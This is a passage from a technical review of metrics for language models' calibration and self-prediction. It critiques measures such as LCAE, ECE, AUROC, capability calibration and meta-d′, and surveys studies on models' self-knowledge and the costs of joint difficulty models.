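Across all 20 models, the hint lowered the average score by 0.67, and the hint and reflection together lowered it by 0.83. Reflection alone lowered it by 0.27, which was not statistically significant. Adding reflection to the hint also made no significant difference, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the combination brings further improvement. Ability did not change detectably in any condition.

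GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar abilities but very different LCAE scores. The researchers infer that equally able models can differ greatly in how well they assess themselves. Whether the scores support this depends on what a model must do to score well on LCAE.

### Problems with the measure

LCAE usually can't fall to zero. A model that gives exactly the Rasch chance on every question still scores the entropy of that chance, which is 0.693 for an error chance of 0.5 and 0.325 for an error chance of 0.1. The best possible score therefore depends on ability. On a question with b = 0, it is 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference is almost as large as the 0.25 between their actual baseline scores. On very hard questions, Claude's best possible score would be lower than GPT-5's. Subtracting the entropy from each score would solve this problem.

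More worryingly, a model that always stated a 50% chance of error would score exactly 0.693, whatever its ability and however hard the questions. This is better than every score Chen and colleagues list for the seven models in their main table, in any of the four conditions.

One reason is that the models stated their chances after seeing their own answers, while the Rasch chance does not take those answers into account. Like Somatori and Kunisato's precision measure, LCAE therefore penalises a model for recognising its lucky successes. If the Rasch chance of error is 50% on every question, a model that states a 1% chance of error for its right answers and 99% for its wrong ones has an LCAE of about 2.31. That is more than three times the score of a model that always says 50%.

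Extreme stated error chances also have a large effect on the score. Chances between 1% and 99% can't produce an LCAE above 4.605, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have stated some outside that range to score 5.870 with reflection. A stated chance of exactly zero makes the score infinite unless the analyst replaces it with a small positive number, and Chen and colleagues don't say what number they used. On a question with a 20% Rasch chance of error, a stated zero adds about 1.4 to that question's score if the replacement is 0.001, and 2.8 if it is 0.000001. Much of the difference between 1.058 and 4.129 could therefore result from an arbitrary choice. The difference still suggests that Gemini used extreme values more than GPT-5 did, which would fit Dai and Wang's finding that a later Gemini model often stated 100% confidence.

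The large improvement from the difficulty hint is also hard to interpret, because the hint and the target come from the same Rasch estimates. A model of average ability could get close to the best possible score by copying the hint, without assessing itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may introduce bias. A fairer test would calculate the hint from other models' results and compare the tested model's stated chances of success with its results on fresh attempts.

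Finally, the 100 test-takers are 20 models, each tested with five prompts. If the unexplained parts of one model's results correlate at 0.8 across the prompts, the data contain about as much information about difficulty as 24 independent models would. For a question that half of the test-takers solve, the standard error of the difficulty estimate would then be about 0.41 instead of 0.20. LCAE treats these difficulty estimates as exact, which is a weakness of every plug-in analysis.

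### How similar are the models' self-predictions?

Moran and Whiting tested whether models differ in which tasks they predict they can solve, or only in how readily they answer yes. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, for yes/no predictions on six benchmarks. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they asked whether the model could answer without seeing the passage, and for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, whether it could answer without seeing the options.

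An ordinary correlation between two models' answers would mix up differences in how they rank the tasks with differences in their cut-offs for answering yes. Suppose A answers yes on 80 of 100 tasks and B answers yes on 40, all among A's 80. Both could rank the tasks identically and use different cut-offs, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.41.

The tetrachoric correlation corrects for this in three steps:

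1. It assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed signal for every task, and says yes when the signal exceeds the model's cut-off.
2. It sets each cut-off from the share of tasks to which the model says yes. Here the cut-offs are −0.84 for A and 0.25 for B, in standard deviations.
3. It finds the correlation between the hidden signals that reproduces the number of tasks to which both models say yes.

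With 40 joint yeses, the result is 1. With 36 it would be about 0.38, and with 32, the number expected by chance, it would be 0.

Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models and used factor analysis to look for hidden factors behind the correlations. If all models ranked the tasks identically, a single factor would explain all of them. They did the same for the models' results, then scored each task on the main confidence factor and the main performance factor and correlated the two scores. They repeated the comparison on contested tasks, which 10% to 90% of models solved and 10% to 90% expected to solve.

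| Benchmark | Variance in confidence, first factor | Second factor | Correlation with performance, all tasks | Contested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | 0.038 | −0.028 |
| MATH | 25% | 12% | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | 0.277 | 0.149 |

On SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, the models largely agree about which tasks are hard and differ mainly in their cut-offs. Moran and Whiting describe LegalBench, a set of questions about contracts, in the same way, but there the second factor is nearly as large as the first. They argue that part of the second factor on such benchmarks is an artefact, because models that almost always or almost never say yes provide little information and so have noisy correlations. The cut-offs were fairly stable across benchmarks,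 in that a model that said yes often on one tended to do so on others. The Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

The factor analysis is less reliable on the two mathematics benchmarks and on SciCode, which tests scientific programming, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory. For SciCode and Omni-MATH, some estimated factors had negative variance, which is impossible for real correlations and suggests that the hidden signals are not normally distributed.

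They also argue that models agree with the true difficulty mostly on tasks that nearly every model solves or fails. Part of the fall from 0.591 to 0.230 on SQuAD is automatic, however, because removing the easiest and hardest tasks narrows the range and so lowers the correlation. If the filter halved the spread of one factor and changed nothing else, 0.591 would fall to about 0.34. It restricts both factors, so it could explain more of the fall than that. (The paper also gives the number of contested SQuAD tasks as 1,015, although it describes a sample of 1,000.)

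### Do models know where they differ from each other?

Models that share perceptions of difficulty could still have some individual self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting looked for it by comparing the models in pairs, using a measure they call pairwise calibration.

Suppose model A predicts that it will solve each of 30 tasks and model B predicts that it won't. If A alone solves nine of them and B alone solves three, the difference in their predictions helps show which model is better at these tasks. It doesn't help if each model alone solves six. The measure is the rank correlation, across all tasks, between the difference in the two models' predictions and the difference in their results. Anything that makes a task look harder to both models cancels out. A positive correlation means that the more confident model tends to do better.

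Pairwise calibration averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These small values are less conclusive than they seem, because one attempt and one yes/no answer give little information about a model's true chance of success or its confidence. If the residual correlation r were 0.5, the model-specific terms u and v both had a standard deviation of 1, and each model had even chances of succeeding and of saying yes, pairwise calibration would average only about 0.15. With the other assumptions unchanged, the 0.037 on SQuAD corresponds to an r of roughly 0.13.

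Even this may overstate how well the models predict their own success on particular tasks. If A is more accurate than B and also predicts success more often, A will often be the only one to predict success and the only one to succeed, even if neither model's predictions are related to which tasks it can do. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, pairwise calibration disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

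In another test, they asked one model on each benchmark, or two on SQuAD, to make the same self-prediction 20 times. They then compared two predictors of that model's success: the share of times it said yes, and the average answer of all the models.

| Benchmark and model | AUROC of the model's own answers | AUROC of all models' average answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
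| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The consensus was better in six of the seven cases. This is a strong reason to ask several models when choosing which tasks to give a model. The model may still know something about itself, because averaging many models' answers removes errors that asking the same model repeatedly doesn't. A direct test would check whether adding the model's own answers improves predictions that already use the consensus.

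The models may also fail to use information they produce. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the explanation the model wrote before saying yes or no, such as the explanation's length and how often it used words like "maybe". On LegalBench, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the model's own yes-or-no answers. It also did better on MATH and MMLU-Pro. But unlike the model, the classifier learned from records of which tasks the model had solved.

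### Solving the problem to find out

The exception on MATH came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The median pairwise calibration for these pairs was 0.129, and calibration was not significant for pairs in which both models or neither had reasoning training. When Moran and Whiting read the explanations, they found that reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could. A rule-based detector, which looked for signs such as numbered steps, calculations and a length above 120 words, found this much more often in reasoning models. The researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand but had no labelled examples to test it on.

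They consider this a confound, because they define self-knowledge as assessing an ability without using it. They also say that the lack of a signal between two reasoning models is to be expected if both are simply computing the answer. That is less clear, because two models that have each tried a problem should both have learned something about their own chances, so their predictions should still differ in informative ways. The signal may be missing because the reasoning models solved so many of the problems that their results rarely differed.

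*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for reasoning. It compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their confidence became more accurate as they reasoned. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the better calibration. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was seven points less accurate than the ordinary version, but it had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues asked each model for its confidence in an answer it had just worked out, so their results concern P(True) and don't show that reasoning models can predict success in advance.

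Philosophers disagree about a similar question in people. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a view that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, without inspecting their own minds. By analogy, a model that finds out whether it can solve a problem by trying it has gained a kind of self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues are interested in a stricter kind, in which a system represents its own internal states as such.

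How much work an attempt takes usually matters more in practice than the definition of self-prediction. A user may be glad that a model took a few seconds to check a short mathematics problem. But a company can't save money by sending a task to the right model if every model has to do the task first, and a prediction about three weeks of work is useful only before the work starts. In a joint model, self-predictions that involve solving the task belong with those made after an attempt.

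### What this means for assuming d = b

These results are evidence against assuming that a task's perceived difficulty equals its true difficulty. The correlation between the confidence and performance factors was at most 0.591. Noise lowers such correlations, since each task's scores depend on one answer from each of about 20 models. If 80% of the variance in each set of scores reflects real differences between tasks, the true correlation would be about 0.74 on SQuAD, 0.47 on MMLU-Pro and still near zero on LegalBench. A joint model is therefore safer if it lets b and d differ and estimates their correlation separately for each benchmark.

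The experiment with the difficulty hint suggests the same. Telling models how hard a question was lowered LCAE considerably, but it should have made no difference if they already perceived difficulty correctly. This is weaker evidence, since the hint may have worked by giving the models a moderate number to copy.

The shared factor on SQuAD and MMLU-Pro does support a simpler assumption, that each task has one perceived difficulty for all models. Comparisons between models' latent gaps depend on this assumption, so they are more credible on factual questions than on legal or mathematical ones. Even on factual questions, the evidence is incomplete, because correlations ignore constant shifts. If one model's perceived difficulties were all one unit lower than the other models', the factor would be the same and that model would merely seem to have a lower cut-off. For the same reason, these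 correlations can't show whether models underestimate difficulty on average.

### Evidence that models can predict themselves

The best-known evidence for individual self-knowledge is in *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They trained models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing out any reasoning. They then trained other models to predict the same properties of those responses from the same examples. On new types of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it.

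Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with extra training that included no questions about the model itself. Its self-predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model may simulate its response internally and then identify the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o when predicting whether Llama would change its answer if challenged. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

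These findings are compatible with those of Moran and Whiting, because predicting an answer is different from predicting whether it is right. A model that mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia can predict perfectly that it will answer "Sydney", but that prediction is no evidence that the answer is wrong. An internal simulation might still help if it showed how strongly the model favoured one answer over others.

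Later studies have tested whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, with mixed results. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found a small advantage without special training (p = 0.021), on tasks such as naming a particular word in a future response. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no advantage after accounting for similarities between models. Models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

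*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) trained models to predict how often a change to a prompt would alter an answer. In one pairing, models had an advantage in predicting themselves, but in another, a Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, one of which measured how their accuracy varied between MMLU subjects. When models had seen the actual questions, their predictions of their own accuracy correlated with their measured accuracy at 0.43. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it at 0.40, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves at 0.62. But only about 4% of the variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to one model, so there was little that a model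 could predict better by knowing itself. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on its own record changes the behaviour it is learning to predict, so its predictions may partly describe how it used to behave.

Models can differ more on individual questions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, while those of Qwen2.5 72B, also trained to predict Llama's correctness, were right 78.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that models have little advantage in predicting their own correctness. However, Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well. These two figures therefore can't show which model was better at telling which questions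 Llama would get right, although the researchers report similar patterns in other tests.

The strongest evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from their internal activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations as it read the question or another model's. The two approaches worked about equally well on full benchmarks, where the models both succeeded or both failed on 75% to 80% of questions. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations predicted its success slightly better. For four models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the advantage in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

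Looking only at disagreements probably exaggerates this effect, because any information in the other model's activations about its own success then leads to wrong predictions. But if activations contained only general information about difficulty, this selection wouldn't create an advantage by itself. Models may therefore contain some information about which facts they in particular can recall. Ashuach and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict their own success, so it's unclear whether the models could put this information into words.

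## What does a joint model add to simple calibration metrics?

Model B in the running example predicts its own performance as if it were one unit more able than it is. Its latent gap is therefore 1 on any set of tasks, while its mean overconfidence depends on which tasks are used.

| Tasks | B's success rate | B's average self-prediction | Mean overconfidence | Latent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at b = −4 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.011 | 1 |
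| The original three | 0.450 | 0.627 | 0.177 | 1 |
| All at b = 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.245 | 1 |

B almost always succeeds on the easiest tasks, so it can't overestimate its chances by much and looks well calibrated there. A gap of 1 produces the most overconfidence when the true chance of success is as far below 50% as the stated chance is above it, as at b = 0.5.

### Comparing models on different tasks

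Suppose another model, C, also has ability 0 but overrates its ability by only half a unit. On tasks at b = 0.5, it states 50% and succeeds 38% of the time, so its measured overconfidence is 12 percentage points. If B's developer tests B only on tasks at b = −4, B's measured overconfidence is 1 point. Anyone comparing the two figures would trust B's self-predictions more, although B overrates its ability by twice as much.

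Giving both models the same tasks doesn't solve the problem if their abilities differ. On tasks at b = 0, B is overconfident by 23 points. A model with θ = 4 and φ = 5 has the same latent gap but is overconfident by only 1 point. As models approach a perfect score on a fixed benchmark, their overconfidence in percentage points has to shrink even if their latent gaps don't.

Real models can appear overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. Across the question sets that Michael and colleagues used, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Models tended to be overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. With a sensitivity of 1, a constant latent gap can't explain this change of sign, because a positive gap produces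 overconfidence on every test. A joint model would have to attribute the change to low sensitivity, noise, or some tests looking easier than others of the same difficulty.

Other researchers have tried to correct for accuracy without modelling difficulty. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two models state 100% for every answer, the more accurate one automatically gets the better ECE and Brier score. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, a larger lead in accuracy tended to go with a larger lead in ECE (the correlation was −0.67, negative because lower ECE is better). One of the paper's corrections compares two models only on tasks that both solved or both failed. Another reweights the more accurate model's successes and failures until its success rate matches the other's. Both corrections often reversed the ranking of the two models.

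These corrections measure something different from the latent gap. A and B state the same chance on every task, so on tasks where their results also agree, their calibration scores must be identical. Yet A's self-predictions are exactly right and B's are too high. Reweighting to lower A's success rate on the original three tasks from 63% to B's 45% also makes A wrongly appear overconfident by 13 points. The corrections may be useful for checking whether two models state their confidence in similar ways. They should not be used to check whether a model's stated chances are correct, because they remove the difference in accuracy that makes B's predictions wrong.

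Researchers can also match the tasks instead of the results. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares models' calibration in African languages with their calibration on English questions of similar difficulty. It scores difficulty using other models' results. This doesn't require fitting a joint model, but it does require results from other models and enough tasks of similar difficulty in both sets.

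### What ECE, the Brier score and AUROC reward

If B stated 45% for each of the original tasks, its ECE would fall to zero, because 45% is its average success rate. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calls this an unfair reward for a predictor that ignores its input. The next table shows the expected scores after many attempts at the three tasks.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stating its true chances | 0 | 0.166 | 0.79 |
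| B, stating chances that are too high | 0.177 | 0.217 | 0.77 |
| B, always stating 45% | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score and AUROC both reflect that B's original predictions are higher on the tasks it is more likely to solve. The constant prediction also becomes miscalibrated when the tasks change. At b = −4, B would still state 45% and be underconfident by 53 points. In a joint model, a constant prediction shows up as a sensitivity of zero.

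However, the Brier score depends on how unpredictable the results are as well as how good the predictions are. B's overconfident predictions score 0.018 on tasks at b = −4, far better than the 0.166 that A gets for perfect predictions on the original tasks. AUROC depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. B's AUROC would be 0.98 if half the tasks were at b = −4 and half at b = 4, and 0.5 if all of them were at b = 0.5, even though B judges itself the same way in both cases.

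A high AUROC can come from recognising difficulty alone. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a predictor that knew each question's difficulty but ignored the answer had a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. We would expect these values from any predictor that states the true chance of a correct answer on each question, when those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

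*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. This happens, for instance, if a model answers one question correctly nine times and the other once, and always gives higher confidence on the first. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) had already argued that the usual metrics measure differences between questions, which doesn't help choose among several answers to the same question.

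A prediction made before an attempt only has to separate the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. AUROC measures this separation, but it can't show whether the predictions reflect the model's particular strengths or only how difficult the questions are in general. The joint model includes the residual correlation r to distinguish the two.

### Capability calibration

The strongest simple alternative to a joint model is capability calibration. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) compares a model's confidence on each query with its success rate over repeated attempts at that query, which is also what P(IK) is meant to predict. The usual approach, which the paper calls response calibration, compares confidence with the result of a single attempt.

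Let c be the self-prediction on a task, p the model's true chance of success and y the result of one attempt. Their decomposition theorem is

average of (c − p)² = average expected value of (c − y)² − average of p(1 − p)

The left side is the capability calibration score. The first term on the right is the expected Brier score for single attempts, and the last is the variance in results due to luck. We derive the theorem by expanding the squares. Because y is 0 or 1, y² = y, so the expected value of (c − y)² is c² − 2cp + p. Subtracting (c − p)², which is c² − 2cp + p², leaves p − p², or p(1 − p). The derivation assumes that c doesn't depend on how the attempt turns out, which holds if the model gives c before the attempt.

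On the original three tasks, B's expected Brier score of 0.217 consists of 0.184 from luck and 0.033 from wrong self-predictions. A's score of 0.166 comes entirely from luck, so its capability calibration score is zero. Separating the two makes comparisons between models fairer, because a model is no longer penalized for being unpredictable.

The correction matters less when we compare several ways of getting confidence from the same model. The luck term doesn't depend on c, so it adds the same amount to every method's expected score, and much of the luck averages out over hundreds of tasks. Yang and colleagues checked how often single attempts would favour a different method than repeated attempts did. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the chance of this exceeded 5% on only two of seven datasets, and was at most 12%.

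Estimating p takes many attempts. Yang and colleagues used 100 per query. Using k attempts adds the average of p(1 − p)/k to the score, which makes it look worse when k is small. With ten attempts per task, B's score would rise from 0.033 to about 0.051. Subtracting an estimate of the added term corrects this bias.

### Predicting the results of repeated attempts

Capability calibration is especially useful for predicting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent,

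pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time but fails on the one attempt we observe. A confidence score of 0 would match this result perfectly, but it would imply that the model will never solve the problem. The model actually has a 99.7% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

Yang and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on harder problems from the AIME competition. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict p from the model's internal activations, and compared its predictions with confidence that perfectly matched one result. The table shows the mean squared error of each for one attempt and for 64.

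| Dataset and model | Perfect match to one result | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B | 0.035, 0.080 | 0.037, 0.015 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.054, 0.154 | 0.047, 0.013 |
| MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b | 0.024, 0.044 | 0.022, 0.003 |
| AIME, Olmo-3-7B | 0.097, 0.340 | 0.109, 0.158 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 0.052, 0.417 | 0.058, 0.299 |
| AIME, gpt-oss-20b | 0.107, 0.222 | 0.097, 0.058 |

Using the measured success rate gave errors of at most 0.004, as expected from the formula. The probe's results are more informative because, in all six cases, its imperfect estimate of p predicted the results of 64 attempts better than perfect knowledge of one result did. The probe was still far off for Qwen3-8B on AIME, and it often did not reproduce the pass@k curve for the whole dataset well.

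The same estimates can help divide a fixed number of attempts among problems. If we divide up the attempts before running any, giving one more to a problem that already has k adds p(1 − p)^k to the expected number of solved problems. If p is 0.5 for one problem and 0.1 for another, the first three attempts should go to the easier problem and the fourth to the harder one. On MATH-500, dividing attempts using either the probe or gpt-oss-20b's stated chances solved more problems than dividing them equally.

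Some models stated their chances of success much more accurately than others. On TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b's stated chances had a capability calibration score of 0.120 (lower is better), compared with 0.264 for random numbers, and a rank correlation of 0.67 with its true success rates. Qwen3-8B solved only 3.1% of the SimpleQA questions, and its stated chances on them scored 0.467, worse than the 0.311 for random numbers. gpt-oss-20b may have done well partly because its reasoning let it work out some of the answers before stating its chances.

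### What capability calibration leaves out

Capability calibration compares each self-prediction directly with the model's own success rate on that task, so it needs no difficulty scale and no other models. But this also makes its score depend on which tasks are in the test. B's score is 0.0001 on tasks at b = −4, 0.033 on the original three tasks and 0.060 on tasks at b = 0.5.

It can also reward a constant prediction when success rates vary little. If Qwen3-8B always stated 3.1% on SimpleQA, it would score at most 0.030, slightly better than the trained probe's 0.031. The problem shows up in the probe's rank correlation, which was only 0.03. Yang and colleagues report rank correlations alongside their main scores for this reason.

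We also can't use a success rate of 50% on one task to predict success on the next, or to judge the model's ability unless we know how hard the task is. The probes' predictions can fail badly when the tasks change. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on school mathematics problems from GSM8K scored 0.029 on new GSM8K problems and a much worse 0.863 on SimpleQA. The model solves 96% of the mathematics problems and 4% of the SimpleQA questions, so a constant prediction of 96% would score between 0.84 and 0.88 on SimpleQA. The probe seems to have learned little more than how often the model succeeds at school mathematics.

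Probes transferred reasonably well between some mathematics datasets, and training on two kinds of question often helped with similar datasets. A difficulty scale is a more direct solution. If other models have attempted the new tasks and some of the old ones, a Rasch model can place the new tasks on the old scale and predict the lower success rate.

### Separating self-knowledge from performance

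Signal detection theory approaches the problem from another side. It asks how much information a model's confidence contains compared with the information the model used for its answers. In the simplest case, the model decides which of two categories an input belongs to, for example whether a sentence is positive or negative. Its ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

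Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. If a model labels 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative sentences as positive, its d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If this model's meta-d′ is 1.92, its ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal observer with that lower d′, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information behind the answers. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of metacognition in language models that the ratio can exceed 1 if the ratings draw on further information.

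*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this measure to three models. In separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been removed from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply as each judgement. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

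| Task and measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative: d′ | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| meta-d′/d′ | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing: d′ | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| meta-d′/d′ | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Missing word: d′ | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| meta-d′/d′ | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

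GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 between the first two tasks, while its meta-d′/d′ hardly changed. Its ratings became less informative because the second task was harder for it, though it still used about the same share of the available information. The two measures can also rank models differently. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the first task than Mistral had on the second, but a lower meta-d′/d′. When models did the same task, the two measures mostly ranked them the same way.

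These results concern confidence in an answer the model has already given, so they can't be compared directly with predictions made beforehand. Like AUROC, meta-d′/d′ doesn't measure overconfidence, so it can't replace the latent gap. It also treats all the sentences in a task as equally hard, so a model may get a higher ratio just by recognising the harder ones.

In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the models that wrongly giving one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 gave that answer less readily in all three tasks, and the other models usually did too. A prompt can therefore move a model's cut-off for giving an answer, which supports the earlier warning that yes/no self-predictions reflect both a model's self-assessment and its willingness to say yes.

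### Open-ended questions

Meta-d′ is hard to apply to most questions that people ask language models, because those questions have more than two possible answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) initially used it on open-ended factual questions but then dropped it. Without a choice between two categories, researchers have to calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio of the two is close to 1 however well the model's confidence tracks its correctness.

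The revised version measures how much the confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether an answer is correct:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of the results, which is one bit if the model is right half the time. I is the number of bits the confidence supplies about those results. If I/H is 0.3, knowing the confidence removes 30% of the uncertainty. Cacioli collected 224,000 answers from four small models and measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in each answer, without asking the models to rate themselves.

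| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, Natural Questions | Accuracy on the most confident half, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 | not stated |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 | 80.1% |

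Models with more metacognitive information gained more accuracy when they answered only the questions they were most confident about. But the model with the largest gain is not always the best choice. The Llama base model gained 26 points and was still less accurate than Gemma, which gained 17. AUROC, a simpler metric, ranked the four models in the same order as metacognitive information on both datasets, so it would have been enough to rank them.

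Earlier versions of the study reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which more accurate models had less informative confidence. Much of this came from the automatic marking. The program often rejected correct answers that appeared inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. After correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions, and Mistral fell from first place to third on TriviaQA. (The paper still describes Gemma as the lowest on both datasets, but its corrected figures put Mistral lower on Natural Questions.) The same errors would bias a joint model, because rejecting many of one model's correct answers would make that model's estimated ability too low and its latent gap too high.

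### False positives

More elaborate statistics can also find differences that don't exist. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2023), in *Evaluating false positive rates of standard and hierarchical measures of metacognitive accuracy*, tested how often this happens. They resampled 46 datasets of people's decisions and confidence ratings to create 5,000 artificial experiments. Each experiment compared two groups from the same population, so any significant difference was a false positive. A sound test should produce a false positive about 5% of the time.

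| Measure | False positives |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 4.7% |
| Meta-d′ | 4.6% |
| Meta-d′/d′, t-test | 4.1% |
| Meta-d′/d′ after taking logarithms, t-test | 5.3% |
| Hierarchical meta-d′/d′, separate prior for each group | 6.7% |
| Hierarchical meta-d′/d′, prior on the difference between groups | 4.5% |
| Hierarchical logistic regression, same slope for everyone | 29.5% |
| Hierarchical logistic regression, separate slope for each person | 4.7% |

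Most of the standard measures, which produce one number per person before comparing groups, did well. The hierarchical measures analyse all the answers together, and their error rates depended on details that many readers would overlook. The worst result came from a regression that predicted success from confidence and assumed the same slope for everyone. Each person's hundreds of answers all reflect that person's own slope, but the regression treats them as independent evidence about the group.

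A joint model that gave every AI model the same sensitivity κ would risk the same error. The error could be worse for language models than for people, because Rausch and Zehetleitner found that this regression produced false positives more often as the number of trials grew, and language model studies often have few models and thousands of tasks. Separate priors can also mislead, because they pull each person towards their own group's average and so exaggerate the difference between groups. Family averages in a joint model could have this effect if a researcher used them to compare two developers.

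Choosing a measure after seeing the results also causes errors. When the simulated researchers tried two measures and reported whichever was significant, the false positive rate rose to about 8%. With nine measures, it reached 17% to 18%. Rausch and Zehetleitner recommend that researchers register their measure before collecting data. This advice applies even more to a joint model, which gives researchers many more choices.

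### What a joint model costs

Calculating one model's ECE on 1,000 tasks takes 1,000 attempts. Capability calibration with 100 attempts per task takes 100,000. A joint fit to 20 models, with ten attempts per model at each task, takes 200,000, and having only 20 models still limits the accuracy of the difficulty estimates. This many attempts is affordable for short questions. But if an attempt costs $100, as it can on long software tasks, 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $1 million for a single model.

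A joint model also requires assumptions about how AI models perceive difficulty. B's latent gap can be 1 or 0 on the same data depending on these assumptions, whereas its mean overconfidence on the original tasks is 0.177 either way. The simple metric supports a narrower claim, but it doesn't depend on an untestable assumption. It therefore makes sense to report the simple metrics alongside any latent gap, and to show how the gap changes under other reasonable assumptions.

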